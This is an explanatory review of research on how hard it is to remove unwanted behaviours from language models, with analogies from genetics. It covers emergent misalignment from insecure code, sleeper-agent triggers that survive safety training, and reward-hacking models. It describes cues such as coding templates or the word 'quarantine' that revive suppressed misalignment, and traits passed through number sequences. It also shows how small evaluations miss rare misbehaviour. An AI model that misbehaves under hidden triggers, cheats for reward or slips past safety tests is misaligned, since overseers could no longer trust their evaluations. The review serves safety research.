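| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
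|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on clean text still scored 41.4, so removing nearly all the toxic text removed only a small part of the behaviour. With every treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan ended up less toxic than the clean one. But toxicity after steering rose again when 4chan supplied more than 10% of the text. Strong steering also made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, and worse than the steered clean model.

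These results measure how well a developer can control toxicity, not how long the control lasts. If someone switches off the steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they used hostile prompts to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% and 38.5% of the time. A company that keeps its weights private might benefit from including some toxic text, but a company that publishes them would be releasing a model with a stronger tendency to toxicity, and users could leave the steering off. Unlike steering, fine-tuning on preferred answers changes the weights, but Li and colleagues did not test how easily further training would reverse it.

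### Adding good examples

Tice and colleagues compared removing bad examples with adding good ones. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that has read them may behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. To test this, the researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI by dropping about 9% of the documents. For others, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved well or badly.

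They tested the models on thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. All the models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. In the test after post-training, the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

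| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth | 67% | 42% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The filtered model picked the misaligned action 31% of the time. With no basis for choosing, it would have done so about half the time, so it was evidently relying on something else it had read, perhaps about how people behave. One would expect this of a propensity, since a model that loses one source for its behaviour will draw on another.

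The advantage of good examples also survived post-training better. Before post-training, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 14 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one, and the model with good examples chose it 36 points less often. Afterwards, the gaps were 6 and 24 points. On each of the four prompts Tice and colleagues tested, the good examples kept a larger share of their original advantage (61–81%) than filtering did (30–70%). Combining the two lowered the rate only slightly further, from 9% to 7%. The effect of adding good data may therefore last longer than the effect of removing bad data, at least through this kind of post-training.

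Adding the good examples only in an extra stage just before post-training, about 1% of the training up to that point, also gave a final rate of 9% and used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Starting at the beginning of pretraining brought little or no extra benefit, as with DETER's suppression of medical knowledge.

Most surprisingly, training on bad examples throughout pretraining also left the final model better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that a model trained on many examples of a behaviour represents it more clearly, so post-training can target it more easily. This cannot fully explain the result, because the safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, not the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios. The model trained on bad examples throughout was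 also less misaligned before post-training than the one trained on them only near the end, despite having had about ten times as many. Its misalignment even fell early in the last tenth of pretraining, while it was still being trained on them, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

They also tested persistence by fine-tuning the finished models on 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Every model stayed close to the rate it had reached after post-training, with no sign of the rebound towards pretraining that other researchers had reported. The gains from good examples therefore persisted, but so did the smaller gains from ordinary post-training. There is less evidence on recoverability, and it is discouraging. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave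 more generally.

The test may also overstate how well the method works, because Tice and colleagues wrote the synthetic documents around many of the same scenarios that they used in the test. On 1,503 scenarios kept out of the documents, the model with good examples still did far better than the unfiltered one (7% against 31% after post-training). But stories in which virtuous AI companions appear in classic novels worked much less well, so the documents may need to resemble the situations the developer is worried about. The test also had the model choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

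### Removing the examples that seem responsible

A developer could try to remove only the training examples that cause a particular habit. In 2026, researchers tried this on OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples and chose several habits that appeared afterwards, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, and using bold type. They then scored every example by how much it seemed to contribute to each habit, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and repeated the fine-tuning.

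Removing the examples chosen by scoring methods generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. The researchers tried four families of methods, including estimates of each example's influence on the weights and the judgement of another language model. A control experiment showed that the methods were sound and could find and remove a behaviour that came from one identifiable set of examples. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated questions. Removing a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9%, while removing the half that the language-model judge rated worst reduced it to zero.

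The habits seem to have had no such source, since training on programming problems alone brought out many of them. Bold type was the easiest habit to identify, but deleting every bold marker from the training examples did not reduce how many answers used it. The researchers' best guess is that fine-tuning puts the model in the role of a chatbot and the habits come with that role. If so, almost any example of a helpful answer could bring out all the habits.

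Refusal was an exception. Removing the examples that scored highest for it made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to the programming problems made it refuse more. Refusing is a propensity, but here it responded to changes in the data more like knowledge does, presumably because the model had learned it from a limited set of examples. The number of sources a model learns a behaviour from may therefore matter more than whether the behaviour is classed as knowledge or a propensity.

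Readers raised several objections. One was that the experiment filtered fine-tuning data and so tells us little about filtering pretraining data, and one of the researchers agreed. OLMo-3's earlier training had also included a lot of chatbot-like text, so some habits may have formed before the experiment began. When the researchers started from an earlier version trained without that text, most of the habits still appeared after longer training, but training on a narrow set of examples reproduced them less well. The result for bold type is the least certain. The researchers found that fine-tuning raised its use from 29% to 96%, but a reader who quickly tried to replicate the result got 69% before any fine-tuning, and found that deleting bold type from the right examples did help.

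### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model could still learn a behaviour even if a filter removed every visible example of it from the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up traits, including misalignment, from text unrelated to them. In one experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

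Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version of the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They use a standing prompt to tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep 10,000 answers that contain only numbers and separators, so a filter for mentions of cats would find nothing to remove. They fine-tune the student on these answers without the prompt about cats, then ask it for its favourite animal.

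Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student shared the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Blank and colleagues found a likely reason. The teacher's prompt acts much like a steering direction added to its activations. This direction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the student learns to imitate them by acquiring a similar direction, which also affects what the student says about animals. A student with a different base model would presumably have to imitate the numbers in another way, which need not affect what it says about animals.

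Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect reliably spreads traits. They found it when they trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) but not when they trained all the weights. It was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size, and it usually required the student to have the same system prompt in training and testing. In one experiment, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers with Qwen's default system prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The effect also appears reliably in OpenAI's models, but the company does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

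Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment can spread even when the student never trains on the teacher's text. The student wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. Misalignment spread more strongly this way than through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. They also trained add-on matrices, however, so their result does not settle the doubts of Nief and colleagues. They also cite work on a realistic training process in which developers filtered out the episodes where a model had cheated to earn reward. The model trained on the remaining episodes still became misaligned.

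Subliminal learning limits what any content-based filter can remove, but only when a model learns from the outputs of a closely related one. It gives no reason to distrust a filter on text that people wrote. It also need not undermine the results from the distilled students described earlier, which started from random weights and so did not share a base model with their teachers. The risk is greatest when a company trains a new model on answers from an earlier version, as OpenAI did with some of the answers that contained goblins. Deleting the word "goblin" from those answers might not be enough. The company would also need to track which model wrote them and what habits that model had.

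## Incomplete penetrance: behaviour that survives in some contexts

A developer who retrains a model and finds no trace of the old behaviour has tested only a few of the prompts that users will write, and the behaviour may still appear under others. Similarly, some genetic mutations affect only some of their carriers. Geneticists call the share of carriers who show the trait the mutation's penetrance, and how strongly the trait shows in those carriers its expressivity. If 30 of 100 flies with a mutation have deformed wings, the penetrance is 30%, however slight or severe the deformities are.

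Both ideas go back to experiments on flies. According to *Chaperone biomarkers of lifespan and penetrance*, Romaschoff noticed in 1925 that only some members of an inbred strain had the abnormal abdomen associated with its mutation, and that some had it worse than others. In the same year, Timofeeff-Ressovsky found that the penetrance and expressivity of another mutation varied with the flies' other genes.

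If a model's weights are like a genome, contexts are like its carriers. Penetrance is then the share of contexts in which a behaviour still appears, and expressivity is how severe it is when it does. A removal can lower penetrance without changing expressivity, so that the model misbehaves rarely but as badly as before.

### Why identical worms turn out differently

To find out why genetically identical animals differ, van Oudenaarden, Rifkin and colleagues counted messenger RNA molecules in single embryos of the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Variability in gene expression underlies incomplete penetrance* (2010). Normal embryos always form a gut, but among embryos with certain mutations, only some form gut cells.

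*Uncertainty and certainty in cellular dynamics* explains this through a short chain of genes. The gene *skn-1* works through several others to switch on *elt-2*, the master gene for the gut. Without a working *skn-1*, most of the genes in between are almost inactive. One of them, *end-1*, stays active, but its level varies widely and randomly between embryos. *elt-2* switches on, and gut cells form, only in embryos where that level passes a threshold.

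In 2011, another group showed that measuring such differences early makes the outcome more predictable. The group used worms with a disabled *tbx-9* gene, about half of which hatch with an abnormal shape (The Panda's Thumb, *Steve Pinker's hair and the muscles of worms*, 2011). Some of the variation came from a related gene that can partly substitute for *tbx-9*, and some came from Hsp90, a chaperone protein that helps other proteins work despite small defects. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* reports that around 70% of embryos with low Hsp90 were abnormal, and that the effects were much milder where Hsp90 was high.

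*Extensive intraspecies cryptic variation in an ancient embryonic gene regulatory network* reports that the loss of *skn-1* has only partial penetrance in the standard laboratory worm. Some embryos still form a gut when researchers suppress the gene by RNA interference, and some do even after the deeper intervention of mutating it. In a related species, *C. briggsae*, the same loss has full penetrance. The difference came from the rest of the animal's genes.

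### Healthy carriers, and doubtful ones

In a study published in 2016, geneticists searched the genetic data of 589,306 people for adults who carried mutations for severe childhood diseases but had no reported sign of them. They screened 874 genes and found 15,597 candidates. They excluded unreliable DNA readings, mutations that were too common or too mild, and people whose medical records showed the disease. This left 13 people with mutations for eight diseases, including cystic fibrosis. One had a mutation in *SOX9*, a gene whose disease-causing mutations usually lead to death in early childhood, according to *Developmental disorders caused by haploinsufficiency of transcriptional regulators*.

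Even these 13 are uncertain. The team could not contact any of them again, often because the original consent forms did not provide for it, so it could not check that each DNA sample was matched to the right records, or that the mutation was present throughout the body and not just in some cells. It confirmed the mutation by a second sequencing method in only five cases.

Later work suggests that most such cases have an explanation. *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans* (Gudmundsson, Singer-Berk and colleagues, 2025) individually examined 734 variants expected to disable a gene and cause severe early disease, and found a reason for the apparent lack of disease in 701 of them. Some reasons are mistakes, such as a sequencing error or a wrong prediction of what the variant does. In other cases, something protects the person from the variant's effects.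 A separate search found 35 people with a variant of the gene *GJB2* that normally causes a lethal skin condition. All 35 also had a second variant further along the gene that cuts the protein short, which seems to stop the harmful version from being made.

In *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants*, Wright, West and colleagues (2019) warn that studies of patients may overstate penetrance, since healthy carriers have no reason to visit a clinic. Safety tests of a language model tend to understate it. If the test prompts come from contexts where the behaviour is rare, the removal will look more complete than it is.

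### Misalignment under a coding prompt

The best-measured example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

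Some of the same researchers studied that gap in a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They tested three remedies that seemed to work: diluting the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the prompts used in training. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. Then they repeated the questions with a standing instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, and models without the bad training do not misbehave when given it.

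For the dilution test, three models were trained on each of several mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

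The good data mostly limited where GPT-4o's misalignment appeared. Even when only a tenth of the data was good, the model seemed safe on the plain questions, but the coding prompt still brought out misalignment. Other reminders of code had a similar effect, including a note that the user is a professional Python programmer, though that note raised the rate less.

Fine-tuning on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still left some misalignment under the coding prompt, so a filter that misses a small share of the insecure code may not be enough. If half of a fine-tuning set is insecure code and a filter catches 95% of it, insecure code still makes up just under 5% of what remains (2.5 parts in 52.5).

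To test whether the effect depended on the large difference between code and conversation, Dubiński and colleagues also built a dataset of recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all the others were safe. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of the answers to a question about making money in the maritime industry. The misaligned answers were not about poison or recipes, so the cue had brought back general misalignment and not just the trained habit. The pattern was less clear in GPT-4.1, which also gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions at higher proportions of poisoned recipes.

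Further training reduced misalignment more than dilution did. The researchers took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code alone and trained them further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of the models' answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate on plain questions. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

In a larger experiment, more of the behaviour survived. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose results Dubiński and colleagues summarise, studied models at Anthropic that had learned to cheat for reward in a realistic training process and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic work, a commercially important use in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

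In the terms used earlier, this is a failure of persistence as well as recoverability. A programmer who asks for an answer as a Python string can bring the behaviour back by accident, without the kind of deliberate attack that Gupta and colleagues made with prompts designed to extract unlearned facts.

### What zero out of 800 can rule out

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to each of eight questions, and none of the 800 answers is misaligned. If the true rate of misaligned answers is *p* and the answers are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.375%, so the result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a good approximation of this limit.

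The rates left after the 10,000 good examples lie on either side of this limit. At a rate of 0.41%, a test of 800 answers would contain no bad ones about 4% of the time, since 0.9959⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04. At 0.04%, it would contain none about 73% of the time. A developer would need about 7,500 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer at the lower rate.

The tenfold difference is based on only about eleven misaligned answers. Three models with 800 answers each make 2,400, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers and the lower rate is about one. Chance would seldom split eleven answers so unevenly, so it is fair to conclude that the coding prompt made a difference, but the counts are too small to show whether the true ratio is five or thirty.

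Sampling more answers does not help if the prompts come from the wrong contexts. A test's overall rate is the average of the rates in each context, weighted by how often the test uses it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22.3% of its answers to prompts with a coding template and never otherwise, and one test prompt in a thousand has such a template. The average rate is 0.0223%, and a sample of 800 answers would have about an 84% chance of containing no misbehaviour. If a company built the same model into a coding tool that sent the template with every request, the model would misbehave in more than a fifth of its answers.

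Even with only eight questions, the average can differ greatly from the rates on individual questions. In one GPT-4o model that had received the 10,000 good examples, all the misalignment under the coding prompt came from two questions. If an average of 0.41% comes entirely from two questions out of eight, the rate on those two is about 1.6%. In the dilution experiment, the average rose with the share of insecure code, but some questions got fewer misaligned answers.

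The 800 answers are strong evidence about the eight questions tested, but weak evidence about other contexts. Assume, generously, that the eight were a random sample of everything users ask, and that 100 answers are enough to settle whether a question brings out the behaviour. If none of the eight does, the share of all questions that do could still be as high as 31%, because at that share eight random questions would all miss the behaviour about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI's goblins were also uneven across contexts, with most appearing under the Nerdy personality.

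### Naming the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting tries to keep a model from generalising bad behaviour in its training data. A developer who has to train on flawed data adds an instruction requesting the behaviour to each example, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when the model is deployed. The usual explanation is that a model told to be evil already gives the bad answers a higher probability, so training on them does less to change how it behaves without the instruction.

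MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in their reinforcement learning, and reported that Anthropic had begun to use it in training its Claude models. The method can also be selective. If the training answers are all in a foreign language and in capitals, a developer can inoculate against the capitals and still train the model to answer in that language.

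But the model may learn to attach the behaviour to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction, then tried other instructions. Several harmless ones, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", led to misaligned answers. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

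Their strangest result concerns a small dataset of 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 trained on this data named Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the behaviour largely disappeared when no instruction was given. When the training instruction was restored, the behaviour appeared in nearly 100% of answers, so inoculation had made it rarer in general but much more common in one context. It also returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation instruction worked far better, and only instructions very close to it brought the behaviour back.

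These experiments may exaggerate what happens in commercial training, where a model usually learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both conditions with models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers after learning from its own answers and 21.6% after learning from another model's. The version that learned from its own answers gave no misaligned answers under related instructions. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning lowered the rate under the training instruction from 6.3% to 3.1%. Learning from its own answers made little difference for Qwen3-32B. The tests used supervised fine-tuning, so they only approximate the reinforcement learning in which MacDiarmid and colleagues succeeded.

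### Similar words and similar states

The wording of a prompt is a poor predictor of its effect, since "be funny" can revive a Hitler persona. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in the model's activations. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, all with the "evil assistant" instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the "evil assistant" instruction. Many other instructions produced rates between these two.

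For each instruction, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and measured its cosine similarity to the average activation over the training examples. They then checked whether instructions with a higher cosine also revived more of the behaviour, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For misalignment, the correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. When they used similarity between the texts of the instructions instead, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

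The difference was greater in a second test, on the habit of writing in capitals. Activations gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while textual similarity gave weakly negative ones of −0.24 and −0.19. Perhaps this is because an instruction not to write in capitals is worded much like an instruction to do so.

Kwon and colleagues note that the correlation does not prove that the similar activations cause the behaviour to return. They also tested only two behaviours in one family of models. Still, the method could help a developer pick out risky prompts without sampling thousands of answers to each. It needs a known training context for comparison, which a developer has after deliberately inoculating a model but lacks if they don't know that a dataset contains poisoned fish recipes.

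### Setting the boundary earlier

Inoculation happens during fine-tuning. The boundary between contexts might be cleaner if the model learned about it before then. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, using midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that produces a chatbot. They invented a token that no ordinary text contains and trained a base model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents said that AI systems may behave unsafely in a special mode named by the token and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sporting advice, with a prompt that placed it in this mode, and tested it without the token.

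The midtrained model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model without the midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Inoculation prompting without midtraining did better on the risky advice and about equally well on the broader tests.

The boundary also leaked. An invented token should have no near-synonyms, but the training prompts and documents surrounded it with ordinary words. The table shows how the model behaved when the researchers told it, without using the token, that it was in one of three modes.

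| Mode named in the prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" brought the risky advice back to about the level of the model with no midtraining. Adding more documents did not strengthen the boundary either. The model did worse with 1.8 billion tokens of them than with 300 million, possibly because it had read so many examples of bad behaviour that the condition attached to them no longer had much effect.

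Results under reinforcement learning were mixed. When O'Brien, Young and colleagues rewarded models only for harmful advice, midtraining on the most varied documents kept misalignment low in every run, but inoculation prompting did not. When they also rewarded the models for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting worked better. The midtrained models then misbehaved more on questions that included such instructions, so the formatting had become an unintended cue. Intervening earlier changed which cues triggered the behaviour but did not reliably make its removal more complete. The settings that worked for this model also transferred poorly to a smaller and a larger one.

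### Modifier gene, environment or learned switch

Geneticists would look for the cause of incomplete penetrance in other genes, the environment or chance. A modifier gene changes the effect of a mutation in another gene, and *Cryptic genetic variation in a heat shock protein* reports one that changes how a mutation affects skin stem cells in worms. Later fine-tuning that made a behaviour more or less common would be a better match for a modifier gene than a cue in a prompt, because the cue is not part of the weights.

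An environment is a closer match for a prompt, since both act from outside. *Stochastic gene expression and environmental stressors trigger variable somite segmentation phenotypes* links variable defects in a vertebrate to outside stresses as well as chance. But the cues in a prompt get their effect from training, whereas the effect of a stressful environment doesn't depend on how the mutation arose. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts in the table above gave the same low rates. The word "quarantine" later raised them only because the model had learned to connect it with bad advice.

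That makes a cue more like a switch that the model has learned, much as some bacteria make an enzyme only when the sugar it digests is present. The switch is imprecise and can respond to the opposite of the original instruction. It also varies between models trained in the same way. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the inoculated models never named Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. Chance during training seems to have caused these differences, as chance during development did among the worms, so if the behaviour doesn't appear when one model is tested, that is weak evidence that it will be absent from the next model trained the same way.

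Whether later training can stop such a trigger from working depends on how firmly the model has learned it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Dubiński and colleagues, deliberately trained models to misbehave on a trigger, and the behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against hostile prompts. The insecure-code models had learned their trigger by accident, and it was weaker. Training on ten thousand ordinary conversations, none chosen to resemble the coding prompt, reduced misalignment under that prompt to 0.41%.

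## Compensation: other pathways that restore the behaviour

A removal can destroy the mechanism behind a behaviour and still fail, because another part of the network may be able to produce the same behaviour. Premise 4 of the argument for depth assumes this does not happen. Geneticists have found the same problem in animals that lack a gene but are healthier than animals that only make less of its product.

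### Knockouts that do less harm than knockdowns

In zebrafish, knocking out a gene often does less harm than knocking it down, even though a knockdown leaves some of the gene's product in place and a knockout is supposed to leave none. In 2015 Kok and colleagues compared the two methods for more than 20 genes, using morpholinos for the knockdowns. According to *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype*, a later zebrafish study, about 80% of the defects that appeared after morpholino knockdown were absent in the mutants. El-Brolosy and Stainier list similar mismatches in yeast, plants, mice and human cells. For instance, several lines of breast cancer cells multiply more slowly when researchers knock down a gene called *MELK*, but normally when they knock it out.

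There are two main explanations. The knockdown reagent may be toxic or interfere with other genes, which is called an off-target effect. Or the mutant may have adapted through genetic compensation, in which changes in the RNA or protein levels of other genes make up for the loss.

Off-target effects can be hard to spot. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) disabled a gene that their own morpholino studies had suggested was important, and the fish grew up normal and fertile. The morpholino results had passed a standard check, in which researchers supply the missing RNA and see whether the defects disappear. Law and Sargent concluded that the fish did not need the gene and that the earlier defects had been misleading.

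The best-known case of compensation concerns *egfl7*, a gene for a protein in the material around blood vessels. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015), Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues found severe blood-vessel defects in zebrafish after knocking down *egfl7*, but no obvious defects in most mutants. The mutants made more Emilins, a group of proteins found in the same material, while the knockdown embryos did not.

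### Knocking down a gene that is already missing

Researchers can decide between the two explanations by giving the knockdown reagent to an animal that already has the knockout. If the reagent acts only on its target, it has nothing left to reduce, and the animal should look like any other knockout mutant. If the reagent still causes the defects, they must come from its effect on something other than the target.

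El-Brolosy and Stainier describe the results in the table for *egfl7* and *Azi1*. Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues (2020) report those for *slc25a46* in *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, and Scanlan and Robin (2024) report those for *pkm* in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*.

| Gene | Knockdown alone | Knockout alone | Knockdown in the knockout |
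|---|---|---|---|
| *egfl7* (zebrafish) | Severe blood-vessel defects | Minor or no defects in most | Minor or no defects |
| *Azi1* (mouse cells) | Fewer cilia | Normal | Normal |
| *slc25a46* (zebrafish) | Misrouted nerve fibres | Normal | Mostly normal |
| *pkm* (fruit fly) | Deaths before adulthood | Normal | Deaths before adulthood |

The flies are the exception. If compensation had been protecting the *pkm* mutants, the knockdown should not have harmed them. Scanlan and Robin tested two separately bred mutant lines and compared the odds of an adult being a knockdown fly in each line with the odds in flies that had an intact gene. The ratios were 1.67 and 1.02, neither significantly different from 1 (no difference). They concluded that the deaths were probably caused by off-target effects. However, the uncertainty range for the higher ratio runs from 0.94 to 3.0, so that line may have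 had some protection. They also ran this test on only one of their three knockdown constructs.

The same control gave the opposite result in the *slc25a46* fish. Buglo and colleagues used CRISPR to damage the gene, which helps maintain the cell's mitochondria. The treated fish had misrouted nerve fibres, but a mutant line bred from them did not. One morpholino disrupted the nerves of normal embryos but not those of the mutants, and a second affected fewer mutants than normal embryos. Buglo and colleagues point out that this also makes leftover function an unlikely explanation for the mutants' health. The morpholinos would have reduced any working protein of the kind that Smits and colleagues found in human knockout cells.

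The control shows that something protects the mutants but does not identify it. Buglo and colleagues found 92 genes that were more active in the mutants than in control fish and 161 that were less active. They named one of these, *anxa6*, as a plausible candidate but did not test whether it compensates.

### The trigger in the cell

Some compensation is a simple feedback loop. The mouse protein RPL22 normally represses a related gene, *Rpl22l1*. In mice without RPL22, the related gene becomes more active, and the animals make proteins normally. Such a loop should also respond to a knockdown, since a knockdown lowers the amount of protein too, so it cannot explain compensation that follows only a mutation.

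Rossi and colleagues found evidence that such compensation does not depend on losing the protein's function. Zebrafish with a mutation in the gene *vegfaa* make more RNA from a related gene, *vegfab*. The researchers gave normal embryos a faulty version of the Vegfaa protein that blocks the working one. These embryos developed the same defects as the mutants, but their *vegfab* RNA did not increase.

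In 2019, two groups traced the trigger to the mutant's RNA. El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, argued that compensation is triggered when the cell destroys faulty messenger RNA containing an early stop signal. Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation*, summarise the proposed mechanism, in which proteins bind to the leftover RNA fragments and help them move into the nucleus. There the fragments may make other genes more active by changing how tightly the cell packs their DNA. These genes often have sequences similar to the damaged gene's, which would explain why the compensation tends to come from its relatives.

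Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) describes another *egfl7* mutant, a fish that made no defective messenger RNA. It had strong blood-vessel defects and no compensation. The milder mutants were healthy because their damaged gene still produced defective messenger RNA.

The second group, Ma and colleagues, agreed that a messenger with an early stop signal is the trigger, but proposed a different route, and the details are still disputed. According to *Genotype to Phenotype*, they proposed that the response needs a protein called Upf3a and a group of proteins called COMPASS, which places a chemical mark on the packaging of DNA. In *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023) later confirmed the role of Upf3a for another zebrafish gene, but found that the compensation there did not depend on this mark or on Upf1, a protein central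 to destroying faulty messengers.

Fernandez-Abascal and colleagues compared three worm mutants that lack different parts of the gene *clh-1*. In two of them, the deletion creates an early stop signal, and the activity of related genes had changed. The third has no early stop signal, and its related genes had normal activity. This third mutant had the fewest offspring, an average of 106 against 250 for normal worms. One of the other two had an average of 261, despite its larger deletion. But the two related genes that changed in that mutant had become less active, so it is unclear how they could compensate for the loss. None of the three mutants responded normally to a touch on the nose, which suggests that compensation can restore some of a gene's functions without restoring others.

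Some compensation does not depend on faulty messenger RNA. The gene *Mesp1* can stand in for *Mesp2* because a stretch of DNA that boosts gene activity already touches *Mesp1* before *Mesp2* is lost, according to *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1*. Compensation can also depend on how mature a cell is. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports compensation within one gene family in young human nerve cells but none in more mature ones.

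### Repair within a single computation

Neural networks can compensate for damage immediately, without any training. In 2022, researchers disabled the parts of the small model GPT-2 that normally did a task and noticed that "backup heads" took over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined this more systematically in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights.

Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the network's running total. After the last layer, the network turns this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the scores determine each token's probability. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each part contributes directly to a given token's score.

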